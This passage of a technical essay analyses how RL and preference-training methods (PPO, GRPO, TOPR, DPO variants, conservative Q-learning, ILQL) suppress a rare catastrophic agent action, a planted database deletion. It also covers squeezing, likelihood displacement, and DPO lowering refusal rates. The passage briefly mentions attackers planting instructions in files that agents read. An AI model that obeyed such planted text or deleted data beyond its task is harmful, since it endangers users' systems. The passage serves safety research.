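Adding the transcript to a GRPO group doesn't help either. Suppose the other fifteen rollouts come from the model itself and all score the same. The transcript gets an advantage of −3.9, which clipping cancels, and the fifteen get +0.26 each. Equal advantages on the model's own samples have no effect on average, so the transcript adds only noise.

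Now suppose the training code divides by the probability under a snapshot, a copy of the policy saved at the start of the current round of updates. This is the usual denominator for rollouts that the model has just produced, and code that treats the planted transcript like any other rollout will use it too. The ratio starts at 1, so the deletion gets the same initial push as in log-probability minimisation. The push stops when the ratio reaches 0.8, and the next snapshot resets the ratio to 1. If updates stop exactly at the limit, each round removes 20% of the remaining probability, and a ten-thousandfold reduction takes

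$$n=\frac{\ln 10{,}000}{-\ln 0.8}\approx 41$$

rounds. Yao and colleagues also tried a much wider range, which lets the probability of a bad token fall by 60% per round. That would cut the number to about ten. In their experiments the wider range sped up training without destabilising it, except when all the data came from the initial model.

However, updates don't reliably stop at the limit. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) points out that clipping cannot affect the first step of a round, when every ratio is still 1, and cannot pull the policy back if that step goes too far. In the disk-space example, one full-size update cuts the deletion's probability by a factor of more than five. If the code takes only one step per snapshot, clipping never acts. Each new snapshot also resets the ratio, so clipping slows the suppression without limiting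 its total. A thousand rounds at the limit would divide the probability by about $10^{97}$, so a planted example that stays in the data can still cause the same damage as plain log-probability minimisation.

Some asynchronous systems, in which one copy of the model writes rollouts while another trains, use both denominators. They clip the ratio to the snapshot, then multiply by the snapshot's probability divided by the writer's. When an editor inserts the deletion with probability 1, the deletion escapes clipping, but the outer weight multiplies its gradient by one millionth. According to Ritter and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2's training discards rollouts that the current policy would be unlikely to produce, such as a planted disaster.

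A developer could leave out the source's probability. *ASymPO* (2026) warns that the shared denominator and the clipping together balance the contributions of good and bad responses, and that training can become unstable without them. A planted deletion would be an extreme case because its probability is far below that of anything the model wrote itself.

### Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE

Le Roux and colleagues treat good and bad examples differently on purpose. Their method, TOPR, gives every good response a weight of 1, so that the model quickly learns good responses it rarely produces. It weights a bad response by its importance ratio, up to a maximum of 1:

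$$\nabla J=\sum_{R(y)\ge 0}\mu(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)+\sum_{R(y)<0}\mu(y)\,\min\!\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)},1\Big)R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y).$$

The gradient that lowers a bad response's probability shrinks gradually as the model stops producing that response, whereas in PPO it drops to zero at a fixed limit. Le Roux and colleagues compare five methods by their weights and by whether the objective is bounded, the gradient has low variance, and learning is fast. The last column below applies each method to the planted deletion, with a source probability of 1 and a reward of −1.

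| Method | Weight on good responses | Weight on bad responses | Bounded | Low variance | Fast | Push on the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of good responses | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Plain REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | No | Yes | Yes | About 1 |
| Full importance weighting | $\rho$ | $\rho$ | Yes | No | No | 0.000001 |
| Truncated importance weighting | $\rho$, at most 1 | $\rho$, at most 1 | Yes | Yes | No | 0.000001 |
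| TOPR | 1 | $\rho$, at most 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.000001 |

An obvious repair is a minimum weight $a$ for bad responses, so that the push never disappears. Le Roux and colleagues prove that any such minimum, however small, makes the objective unbounded. Once the ratio is below $a$, a bad response with a reward of −1 contributes

$$-a\Big(1+\log\frac{\rho}{a}\Big)$$

to the objective, and this grows forever as $\rho$ goes to zero. They conclude that the model must eventually degenerate, as it does under plain REINFORCE. The argument depends on "eventually". With a minimum of 0.01, the disk-space example would need roughly 400 full-size updates for a thousandfold reduction, and a developer could simply remove the example at that point. The minimum is ruinous only if the example stays in the data indefinitely.

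Le Roux and colleagues tested TOPR on Llama 3 8B with 16 sampled solutions per GSM8K problem, each given a reward of +1 or −1. PPO made little progress because most examples soon fell outside its clipping range. DPO did better, and TOPR did best. Training only on correct solutions gave substantially lower accuracy than training on both correct and wrong ones. On MATH, a set of competition problems, TOPR nearly doubled the original model's accuracy. In a run of several iterations on GSM8K, the researchers kept one correct solution per problem and filled the rest of the data with wrong ones. Accuracy reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for uniformly sampled data.

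In these experiments, though, the model had written all the wrong solutions itself at the start of each iteration, so their ratios began at 1. The results show that a model can learn a lot from its own common mistakes, even when its policy has changed somewhat since it made them. A developer could give a planted example the same starting ratio by dividing the deletion's current probability by the model's own initial probability of it. The weight would then start at 1 and shrink, much as in negative preference optimization, and 1,000 updates in the disk-space example would make the deletion about two thousand times less likely.

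### Lowering the baseline

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, dispense with the ratio. Their method, AsymRE, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(r(y)-V)\log\pi(y)\big],$$

where $V$ is a baseline that the developer chooses. The planted deletion gets its full push, and the protection against collapse comes from setting $V$ slightly below the behaviour policy's average reward $V^\mu$, so that good responses outweigh bad ones. If each response has a logit of its own, training converges to

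$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\max\big(0,\ \mu(y)(r(y)-V)-\tau\big)}{V^\mu-V},$$

with $\tau$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. A response that scores below the baseline ends up with a probability of exactly zero, whatever its probability at the start. When $V$ reaches $V^\mu$, the final policy abruptly narrows, usually to a single response.

Arnal and colleagues saw the same threshold when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, using solutions from a copy of the model that they refreshed every 250 steps. With the baseline at each problem's average reward, all seven runs collapsed. Lowering it by 0.1 kept training stable, even though the wrong solutions kept their full weight, which seems to conflict with a strict reading of Le Roux and colleagues' argument. Le Roux and colleagues did see plain REINFORCE collapse with a baseline of zero, although most of their GSM8K examples were correct and the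 overall average reward was therefore above zero. This was probably because zero was still above the average on the hard problems, where most solutions were wrong.

A baseline can also be too low. Suppose 90% of the data is safe actions with reward 1 and 10% is planted database deletions with reward −1. With $V=0.7$, just below the average reward of 0.8, the deletion's final probability is zero. With $V=-2$, the deletion counts as better than the baseline, and its probability rises from one in a million to 3.6%.

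### Cutting negative examples further

Other methods reduce the influence of bad examples more than PPO does. *BAPO* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that tokens with negative advantages dominated the loss in off-policy training, partly because models write longer answers to problems they fail. Its method raises both clipping limits at each step until good tokens make up a target share of the loss. If the lower limit rose from 0.8 to 0.9, reducing a bad token's probability ten-thousandfold would take about 87 rounds instead of 41. When Xi and colleagues instead reduced the lower limit to include more low-probability bad tokens, performance fell and the model's outputs lost variety faster.

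The one direct experiment on agents, *Succeed or Learn Slowly* (Papoudakis, Coste and colleagues, 2025), trained Llama 3 8B to operate Android apps. Its method, SoLS, never clips updates from good actions and allows updates from bad ones only while the importance ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2. On 80 tasks from the AndroidWorld benchmark, SoLS succeeded 51.3% of the time. A comparison method that kept the full updates from bad actions reached 32.1%. PPO reached 28.3%, but unlike the other two methods, it did not reuse old successes.

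The experiment provides no evidence about planted disasters because it measured how often agents completed tasks, and its replay memory stored only successful steps. The upper limit of 1.2 is a safety concern because if an agent's probability of a harmful action has doubled since the data was collected, SoLS does nothing, while PPO pushes that probability down twice as hard. Papoudakis and colleagues acknowledge that the cautious updates may also fail to correct an initial model that is poor at certain types of action.

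### Two ways to keep the best policy in place

Cao and colleagues study off-policy updates that multiply each response's gradient by a weight and an advantage. They prove that only two designs for such updates can leave the best policy unchanged once training has found it.

One way to stop the updates once the policy is optimal is to weight each whole rollout by its importance ratio. Without a KL penalty, the best policy never takes a bad action. The action's advantage is still negative, however, so an update that includes it keeps pushing the policy away from it unless its weight is zero. The importance ratio makes the weight zero because the best policy gives the action zero probability.

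The other design is the KL-penalised update with a finite target. At its optimum, every advantage is zero, regardless of where the data came from. Cao and colleagues show that this update amounts to minimising the variance of the responses' scores (reward minus the KL penalty) within each group. They also link it to value-based reinforcement learning, which trains a model to predict future reward.

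The proof constrains the weights only at the optimum, so it doesn't justify PPO applying zero push to a bad action that still has a one-in-a-million probability. An update could push hard against that action and still satisfy the constraint, provided that the push vanished by the time the policy was optimal.

Cao and colleagues also find that lowering the baseline by $\delta$ in off-policy training is the same as adding $\delta$ times an imitation loss on the data, which keeps the policy close to the data. In ordinary on-policy training, the baseline only reduces noise. With the KL penalty in place, off-policy training with a lowered baseline is equivalent to a game in which an adversary picks the reward function that makes the policy look worst while still fitting the observed rewards, and the policy does as well as it can against that choice. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning,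 where a policy is learned from a fixed dataset, call this principle pessimism. Conservative Q-learning applies it to estimates of future reward.

With pessimism, the guarantee no longer requires data that covers everything any candidate policy might do. The learned policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data does cover, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of prompts. But the guarantee is about average reward, with each step's reward between 0 and 1. Even with a million prompts, the permitted error is at least on the order of one in a thousand, which is too large to rule out a one-in-a-million disaster.

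Lowering the baseline also slightly weakens training against a planted deletion, because the imitation loss applies to everything in the data. With $\beta=0.1$, a reward of −1 and a shift of 0.1, training would stop after reducing the deletion's odds by a factor of about 8,000 instead of 22,000.

OAPL, a method from Ritter and colleagues, uses regression toward a finite target, with no importance weights or clipping. It trains the policy until the log of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the model that wrote it equals the response's advantage divided by $\beta$. OAPL matched an existing coding model while using about a third as many training samples, some of them from a copy of the model that was 400 updates behind. But the choice of denominator matters even more in OAPL than in PPO. With $\beta=0.1$ and an advantage of −1, the target log-ratio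 is −10. If the denominator is the model's own earlier probability, training lowers the deletion's probability by a factor of 22,000. If the denominator is the editor's probability of 1, the target probability is one in 22,000, so training raises the deletion's probability from one in a million to one in 22,000.

### When a zero push is correct

If the goal is average reward, an action that the model hardly ever takes matters very little. Suppose deleting a database is as bad as failing 1,000 tasks. If the agent deletes one in a million tasks, the expected harm equals one extra failure per thousand tasks, so any remedy that lowers its success rate by more than a tenth of a percentage point makes the average worse. Arnal and colleagues similarly argue for favouring good examples in off-policy training because a model has less to learn from another model's mistakes, which it might never have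 made itself.

The calculation changes when the harm is enormous. If a deletion is as bad as a million failed tasks, a one-in-a-million chance of deletion on each task has the same expected harm as failing every task. Importance weighting can represent this correctly. A ratio of one millionth times a penalty of one million gives a weighted penalty of about 1 each time the example is used. As the deletion becomes rarer, the weighted penalty shrinks in proportion to the expected harm.

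Clipping prevents this because it sets the gradient to zero however large the penalty is, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes the size of the penalty as well. A developer who wanted to use importance weights in this way would have to turn off both. Changing only the final action in one of the model's own rollouts would also help, because low ratios on a beginning the model didn't write would shrink the weight further. Neither Le Roux and colleagues nor Arnal and colleagues tested penalties of this size on language models, as all their rewards were +1 or −1.

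A zero push is also wrong when deployment differs from training, because the importance ratio corrects only for the difference between two policies on the training tasks. If a dangerous situation is a hundred times more common among users than in training, the weight on its examples is a hundred times too small. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 1.5, which flattens the model's probabilities, would also make the deletion in the disk-space example about 80 times more likely. An attacker can make a rare situation common by planting instructions in a file that the agent reads. A better weight would combine the model's probability of the command once the situation has arisen, which a developer can measure directly, with an estimate of how often users or attackers will create that situation.

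## What happens to other responses when a rare one is pushed down?

Log-probability minimisation and DPO can make a planted deletion far less likely. Because the probabilities of all the actions sum to one, the same update also changes the probability of every other action the agent might take in that situation. Even when the rare action had almost no probability to begin with, pushing it down can shift a lot of probability between the others.

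### One update on four actions

Suppose an agent has four options for freeing disk space, and a developer trains it to minimise the log-probability of the last one, using full-size steps.

| Action | Before | After one step | After five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the package manager's cache | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.992 |
| Ask the user first | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.006 |
| List the largest files | 0.0999 | 0.063 | 0.002 |
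| Delete the database | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 0.00000001 |

The first step lowers the deletion's logit by 0.9999 and raises each other action's logit by the probability of that other action, so the logits for clearing the cache, asking and listing rise by 0.70, 0.20 and 0.0999. The softmax multiplies each old probability by the exponential of its logit change, which gives 1.410 for clearing the cache, 0.244 for asking, 0.110 for listing and 0.00004 for the deletion. Dividing each by their total, 1.764, gives the new probabilities.

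The probability of clearing the cache rose by almost 0.1. Less than a thousandth of that increase came from the deletion, and the rest came from the two cautious options, which each lost about a third of their probability.

Ren (2025) describes a "squeezing effect" in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis that draws on work with Danica Sutherland. When a negative update pushes down one option in a simple classifier, that option always loses probability and the most likely of the other options always gains. The effect is stronger when the distribution is more peaked and when the unwanted option is rarer.

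A short calculation shows why. For a small step of size $\eta$ against a rare action, the log-probability of any other action $k$ changes by approximately

$$\eta\,\Big(\pi(k)-\sum_j \pi(j)^2\Big).$$

The sum is the chance that two independent samples from the model are the same action, which is 0.54 here. Only actions more likely than that gain probability, so clearing the cache gains, at 0.70, and asking the user does not. If the agent had a hundred equally likely alternatives, the sum would be 0.01 and none of their probabilities would change. The rare action's own probability hardly matters, so pushing down a deletion with a probability of one in a billion would disturb the other options about as much as pushing down one with a probability of one in 10,000.

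After five steps, the agent asks the user in 0.6% of cases instead of 20%. In a million such situations, the training would prevent about 100 deletions and about 194,000 questions. A developer who tracked only deletions would see a complete success. If asking had been the most likely option, the same steps would have made the agent ask almost every time, which is safer but possibly very annoying. The loss doesn't indicate which outcome the developer wants.

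Pushing down a common action has a very different effect. One full-size step against clearing the cache would lower its probability from 0.70 to 0.59 and raise that of asking from 0.20 to 0.28. It would also make the deletion about 15% more likely.

Giving the planted example a smaller weight doesn't solve the problem. By the chain rule, any loss that depends only on the deletion's probability shifts the vector of four logits in the same direction, and the weight changes only how far it shifts. Unlikelihood training would cause the same squeezing for the same amount of suppression, although it would take a very long time to suppress a rare action that much. Changing the direction requires a loss that also depends on the other actions.

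A strong enough KL penalty would limit this squeezing and keep the other three actions near their original proportions. The first step in the table moves the policy 0.025 away from its starting point in KL divergence, while removing only the deletion would move it 0.0001. The penalty is therefore about 250 times more sensitive to the squeezing than to the suppression the developer wants, and it can't stop the deletion's probability from falling. It has to apply in the situation where the squeezing happens, so a penalty measured only on ordinary coding tasks might not be enough.

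### Preference pairs and longer responses

A preference pair also changes where the probability goes. If a developer pairs asking the user with deleting the database and treats each as a single choice, DPO raises the logit for asking, lowers the logit for deleting and leaves the other logits unchanged. Moving each by 1 would raise the probability of asking from 0.20 to 0.40 and lower the probability of deleting to 0.00003, almost as low as in the earlier example. Ren confirms that the squeezing effect cancels out in this case, but points out that it returns in longer responses.

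The cancellation requires both responses to follow exactly the same text, which is true of the first token on which they differ but not of later ones. Once the rejected command has begun with `rm -rf /var/`, for example, training pushes down the tokens that complete the database's path, and the chosen response does not push them back up. The probability they lose moves to the model's most likely alternative for finishing a forced delete. Even if the agent rarely begins such a command, the change can spread to other contexts, especially similar ones, because the same parameters produce the probabilities in every context.

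Ren tested this with a tiny model that has a 16-token vocabulary and predicts each token from the one before it. Training on random positive sequences made its predictions flatter. Adding random negative sequences of the same length, with equal and opposite weight, made its predictions more peaked.

The same thing happened in language models. Ren trained Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 chat preference pairs and tracked the probabilities of many kinds of response, including rephrasings, answers to other questions and scrambled words. During DPO, most of these probabilities fell, including those of the chosen responses. The probability rose for a sequence made by taking the model's most likely token at each position. Some of the trained models also repeated themselves, thanking the user over and over.

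Ren's remedy is to train the model to imitate both the chosen and the rejected responses before running DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer improbable. With ChatGPT as judge, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with an ordinary model before DPO and 69% after four epochs (passes through the data). With Claude as judge, it won 47% and 60%.

For a catastrophic action, such as deleting a database, this would mean teaching the agent to do it and then relying on DPO to undo that training. Ren warns against using the method on sensitive or inappropriate material and suggests imitating a varied set of good alternatives instead. This fits the formula above, because spreading probability over several good options lowers the sum of squares, which weakens the squeezing. A developer could write several acceptable next steps for the dangerous situation and train the agent on those first.

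### How a distant rejected response satisfies DPO

DPO's loss depends only on the margin, which is the chosen response's gain in log-probability minus the rejected one's. Suppose the log-probability of a rejected red-team transcript falls by 50 during training while the chosen response's stays the same. With $\beta=0.1$, the margin times $\beta$ is 5. The weight on both responses is then $\beta\,\sigma(-5)$, about 1.3% of its starting value, so the pair has little further effect on training even though the chosen response has become no more likely.

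The log-probability of a 100-token response falls by 50 if each token's probability is cut by only about 40%. If the model already gives the chosen text a high probability, that probability has little room to grow, so nearly all of the margin will come from lowering the probability of the rejected text, as in the disk-space pair. Some of the margin may come from the red-team model's writing style, which also distinguishes the two texts.

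If the developer only wants the deletion to become rarer, it's fine for the margin to come from lowering the rejected action's probability. It's a problem if the chosen action was supposed to become more common. The DPO loss would be the same if the agent asked the user a tenth as often as before, provided that the deletion's log-probability fell by another 2.3.

In 2024, Shusheng Xu and co-authors showed that this is a general weakness of DPO. Because the loss compares only the two responses in each pair, a policy can minimise it while giving most of its probability to a response that isn't in the data. In their experiments, DPO performed worse when the model's own outputs differed from the responses in the preference data.

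The remaining 1.3% of the push may also do harm. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, links squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well from the chosen ones. Their loss is small, but DPO's fading weight often doesn't shrink their gradients enough. A planted disaster is likely to be an easy negative from early in training.

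### Gate-DPO

Mouiche and Bahi measured the damage and tried to prevent it by weakening the penalty on rejected responses that have become improbable. Their method, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected response's term in the DPO margin by a factor

$$g=\sigma\big(50\,(s-0.10)\big),$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities. The factor is close to 1 for ordinary text, one half when the typical token has a probability of 0.10, and 0.7% at the lowest. A second version replaces $s$ with the token probability at the tenth percentile and 0.10 with 0.005, and its factor never falls below 44%.

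The table gives average changes in log-probability for Pythia-410M, a small language model, after training on chat preferences. IPO and Cal-DPO are variants of DPO with finite targets.

| Method | Chosen | Rejected | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, average token | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |
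| Gate-DPO, tenth percentile | +1.30 | −7.60 | −3.86 |

Under plain DPO, the log-probability of the most likely response rose by 5.85, while that of the chosen response fell by about 11.9, making it about 150,000 times less likely. Ren's extra imitation stage didn't help on this measure, because the log-probability of the chosen responses still fell by 12.20. The drop for unrelated text is less worrying than it looks, because that category includes scrambled words, to which a good model should assign low probability.

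The drop in the chosen responses varies a lot between models, from 0.06 in LLaMA-7B to 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B. Results also vary within a single model. The Pythia-410M baseline was −4.84 in the tests of the gate's settings, instead of −11.90, although Mouiche and Bahi describe the training budget as the same.

Part of the gate's benefit comes from preserving the training signal. The rejected response adds less to the margin, so DPO's weight on the pair shrinks more slowly. In Pythia-410M, that weight fell by 43.5% over the measured part of training under plain DPO and by about 25% with either gate.

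For catastrophic actions, though, the gate is a drawback, because it weakens the penalty on actions that are already improbable. The size of this effect depends on the length of the tool call. If a call with a probability of one in a million is twenty tokens long, its typical token has a probability of 0.5, and the first version of the gate leaves the penalty at full strength. With five tokens, the penalty starts at 14% of full strength, and with a single token, at 0.7%. For a long red-team transcript whose typical token has a probability of 0.05, the penalty would start at about 8%. The second version can miss a single improbable token in a long call, which also leaves the penalty at full strength.

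The gate can leave the rejected response more likely than it was before training. Chosen and rejected responses are usually similar, so raising the probability of one tends to raise the other's, and the weakened penalty may not offset this. In LLaMA-7B, after Ren's extra imitation stage, the tenth-percentile gate raised the rejected responses' log-probability by 2.17, making them almost nine times as likely. That increase may be acceptable when the rejected response is a slightly worse chat reply, but not when it deletes a database.

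Cal-DPO looks more suitable. With $\beta=0.1$, it aims to lower the rejected response's log-probability by 5, which would make the response about 150 times less likely, and a developer could aim for a larger fall for a dangerous action. However, Mouiche and Bahi did not test safety with any of these methods. Their only evidence about answer quality is a comparison on 30 prompts, in which two GPT models chose the gated versions 52% to 69% of the time.

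### Likelihood displacement

The four-action example treats each action's logit as an independent number. In a real model the logits depend on each other, which can make a chosen response less likely even when DPO trains on a single pair of one-word answers. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for any fall in the chosen response's probability during preference training, and calls it catastrophic when the probability goes to something much worse, such as a response with the opposite meaning.

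In one experiment, three models were trained to prefer one word over another in reply to a single prompt. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" became more likely.

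A language model computes each token's logit by multiplying a vector for that token, $W_z$, with a vector $h$ that summarises the text so far. A DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_+-W_-$, the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. The logit of any token $z$ then changes in proportion to

$$W_z\cdot(W_+-W_-).$$

Suppose the vectors differ along a single scale of agreement, with "Yes" at 2, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves $h$ by +1, towards agreement. The logit of "Yes" rises by 2, that of "No" falls by 1 and that of "Never" falls by 2. The margin between "No" and "Never" has grown, as DPO requires, but the model is now more likely to say "Yes". This happens because the two words are similar, so whatever they have in common cancels and only their difference affects the update.

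For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity that they call the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_+$ be the sum of the vectors $h$ over all positions in the chosen response, and $H_-$ the same for the rejected one. The score is

$$H_+\cdot H_- - \lVert H_+\rVert^2,$$

and a higher score predicts more displacement. They sorted preference data by this score, trained on groups of 512 pairs, and found that the ranking matched the size of the fall in the chosen responses' probability. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict it.

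They also ran a safety experiment in which Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two replies to each harmful request and were then trained with DPO to prefer refusals. Both models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both replies were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. Training lowered refusal rates on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on new prompts. No pair favoured a compliant reply over a refusal, and training only on the pairs with two refusals also lowered the rates.

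Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. Adding an imitation loss on the chosen replies also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates more. A different set, made up of human-labelled pairs of replies from various other models, caused no displacement.

This experiment complicates the advice to prefer on-policy examples, because its harmful pairs were on-policy and its harmless ones came from other models. The outcome depended on how different the two replies in a pair were. If the agent asks the user in one reply and deletes the database in the other, the replies are probably different enough. Pairs of two cautious replies, such as asking permission and refusing outright, are riskier, because the experiment suggests that the agent could end up doing neither.

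A pair of commands that differ only in a path is harder to judge. The pair is attractive because it isolates the mistake, but the two responses are almost identical. Edit distance was a poor guide, so a developer can't tell from reading the pair whether it is dangerous. The developer could check each pair in advance by computing the score, which takes one pass of the model over the data and no training.

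### Negative examples that the model wrote itself

Penalising a model's own mistakes can work very well. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics problems, updating it only on its wrong answers. The table shows its accuracy on a first attempt and the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts. The second figure measures whether the model can still find a variety of solutions.

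| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| PPO, both | 76.6% | 96.3% |

Here the positive examples narrowed the model's behaviour. The negative updates raised the alternatives in proportion to their existing probabilities, as in the squeezing effect, but had the opposite result because a model's own mistakes are usually fairly probable. Pushing one down frees a substantial amount of probability, so several alternatives can gain at once. For example, asking the user became more likely when training pushed down clearing the cache.

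In the objective that Zhu and colleagues analyse, the push on a wrong token with probability $\pi$ is proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$, and the push on each alternative is also multiplied by $\pi$. The updates therefore shrink as the mistake becomes rare, as they do in unlikelihood training. This protects the other actions, but it would also leave a planted deletion almost as likely as before.

Fahim Tajwar and co-authors compared preference training methods in 2024 and found that methods that sample from the current model, or that push down bad responses, generally did better than methods that only imitate good responses from a fixed dataset. Their results support using negative examples, but the comparison covered ordinary preferences, not actions that the model almost never takes.

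On-policy negatives can also hold back correct answers. Ren reports that when GRPO trained a model on its own attempts at mathematics problems, the correct answers gained less probability on most questions than when training ignored the wrong answers. Many wrong answers contain correct steps, and GRPO penalises those along with the error. Even so, average accuracy across five benchmarks was 41.1% with GRPO and 39.8% when training ignored the wrong answers. It rose to 41.9% when GRPO's penalty was weakened only on the tokens that most resembled correct answers. Penalising a red-team transcript poses the same problem, because most of the commands before the deletion may be ones a good agent would run.

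## What can be taken from offline reinforcement learning?

A set of red-team transcripts is a fixed record of actions that someone else took. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on such a record with no further trial and error, and most of its methods aim to keep the policy away from actions not in the record. This only partly matches the problem of catastrophic tool calls.

### Why untried actions look too good

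Many offline methods learn a value function $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the total reward that follows from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Suppose the dataset records that an agent took action $a$ in situation $s$, received reward $r$ and arrived in situation $s'$. Q-learning then moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount on future reward. The maximum runs over every possible action, including ones that nobody took in $s'$. For those the network can only guess, and the maximum picks out the guesses that are too high. If 1,000 untried commands are all worth exactly 0 and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 3.2. Training passes that error back to earlier actions, and the finished policy heads for the overrated command.

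An offline agent can overrate actions that its data doesn't include, a problem that Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) call extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. An agent that could act would try such an action, see the poor result and lower its estimate, but an offline agent can't. In one experiment, two agents learned to control a simulated one-legged robot from identical data, but only one had chosen the actions that produced the data. The other did much worse in every trial. When the data came entirely from an expert, the offline agent soon switched to overrated actions that weren't in the data, and it failed to learn the task.

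The database deletion is different because developers already know it is disastrous and can label an example of it. The model already gives it a probability of only one in a million, and the problem is that this is still too high. PPO and GRPO don't choose actions by maximising over estimated action values, so this route to disaster is largely absent from ordinary agent training.

### Conservative Q-learning

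Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the Q-learning loss. For a situation $s$ in which the dataset contains action $a_D$, the loss is

$$L=\alpha\Big(\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-Q(s,a_D)\Big)+\tfrac12\big(Q(s,a_D)-y\big)^2,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the maximum, so the highest-rated actions dominate it. Minimising the bracket lowers those actions and raises the recorded one.

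Kumar and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is large enough, the policy's estimated value will, with high probability, not exceed its true value. Their agent, trained on only 1% of another agent's recorded play of the Atari game Q\*bert, scored 14,012, while the best earlier method scored 384.

Now let a language model's logits $z_a$ play the part of the values. The bracket becomes

$$\log\sum_a e^{z_a}-z_{a_D}=-\log\frac{e^{z_{a_D}}}{\sum_a e^{z_a}}=-\log\pi(a_D),$$

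which is the ordinary loss for supervised fine-tuning, or imitation of recorded text. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, point out the same equivalence for single tokens. A developer who fine-tunes an agent on good transcripts is therefore already applying the conservative penalty, though without the squared error that ties the values to rewards.

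The derivative of the bracket with respect to the logit of any action $k$ is

$$\pi(k)-\mathbf{1}[k=a_D].$$

The push on an action that the dataset doesn't contain equals $\pi(k)$, the action's softmax probability. Suppose there are two actions, and the recorded one has a value of 1. If the value function overrates the unseen action at 5, the push on it is 0.98. If the unseen action's estimated value is −10, the push is 0.000017. A push that depends on the action's probability suits offline reinforcement learning, where an unseen action does harm only if the policy prefers it to the alternatives.

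Imitating a safe action pushes down the database deletion's logit with a gradient of one in a million, exactly what the unlikelihood loss gives, without anyone having to specify the deletion. It pushes down the logit of every other equally probable action just as hard, including harmless ones.

### Restricting the policy to familiar actions

Fujimoto and colleagues constrain the policy instead of the values. Their method, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), trains a generative model to propose actions like those in the dataset, adjusts the proposals slightly, and takes the one with the highest estimated value. They prove that the basic version does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any situation in the dataset, provided the environment is deterministic and has a finite number of situations. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) introduced a version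 for discrete actions, which are the closest case to choosing tokens. That version outperformed earlier algorithms on Atari games.

A rough equivalent for language models is to block tokens whose probability is below a cutoff. A 1% cutoff would block a deletion that is rare because of a single improbable file path, but not an equally rare deletion whose tokens are each fairly probable. It would also block an unusual file name that the agent needs for legitimate work.

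Planted examples can undermine the constraint. If the generative model is trained on red-team transcripts along with the rest of the data, deleting the database becomes a familiar action, and only the value function is left to prevent the agent from choosing it.

### Implicit language Q-learning

Snell and colleagues adapted these ideas to GPT-2 small, an early language model. Their method, implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), estimates a value for every possible next token. It replaces the maximum in the Q-learning target with an estimate near the top of the range of values for recorded tokens, so the target never depends on a guess about an unseen one. They also add a small amount of the conservative penalty. To generate text, they adjust an imitation model $\hat\mu$, trained on the same dataset, with the learned values:

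$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\hat\mu(a\mid s)\,e^{c\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))}.$$

Here $V(s)$ is the value of the situation and $c$ is a multiplier.

One test used 4 million Reddit comments, with a reward of −10 for toxic replies, −5 for moderately toxic ones and 0 for the rest. In another, the model asked questions to identify an image. It lost one point for each turn the image remained unidentified and two for each "yes" or "no" answer.

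| Method | Reddit toxicity | Image questions |
|---|---|---|
| ILQL | 0.0 | −5.57 |
| Values learned without repeated improvement | 0.0 | −5.91 |
| Imitation of the best examples | −0.74 | −7.48 |
| Imitation of all examples | −3.51 | −10.85 |

The toxicity result is encouraging for training on negative examples, because a model that learned from comments labelled toxic or non-toxic produced fewer toxic comments than a model that imitated only the non-toxic ones. But toxic comments were common in the data, which is clear from the score for imitating all the comments, whereas the database deletion is rare.

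Optimising the values also affected behaviour that the reward didn't cover. With upvotes as the reward, ILQL scored −5.00 on toxicity, worse than the model that imitated all the data. An agent whose value function covers only task completion could likewise come to favour commands that complete the task but destroy something else.

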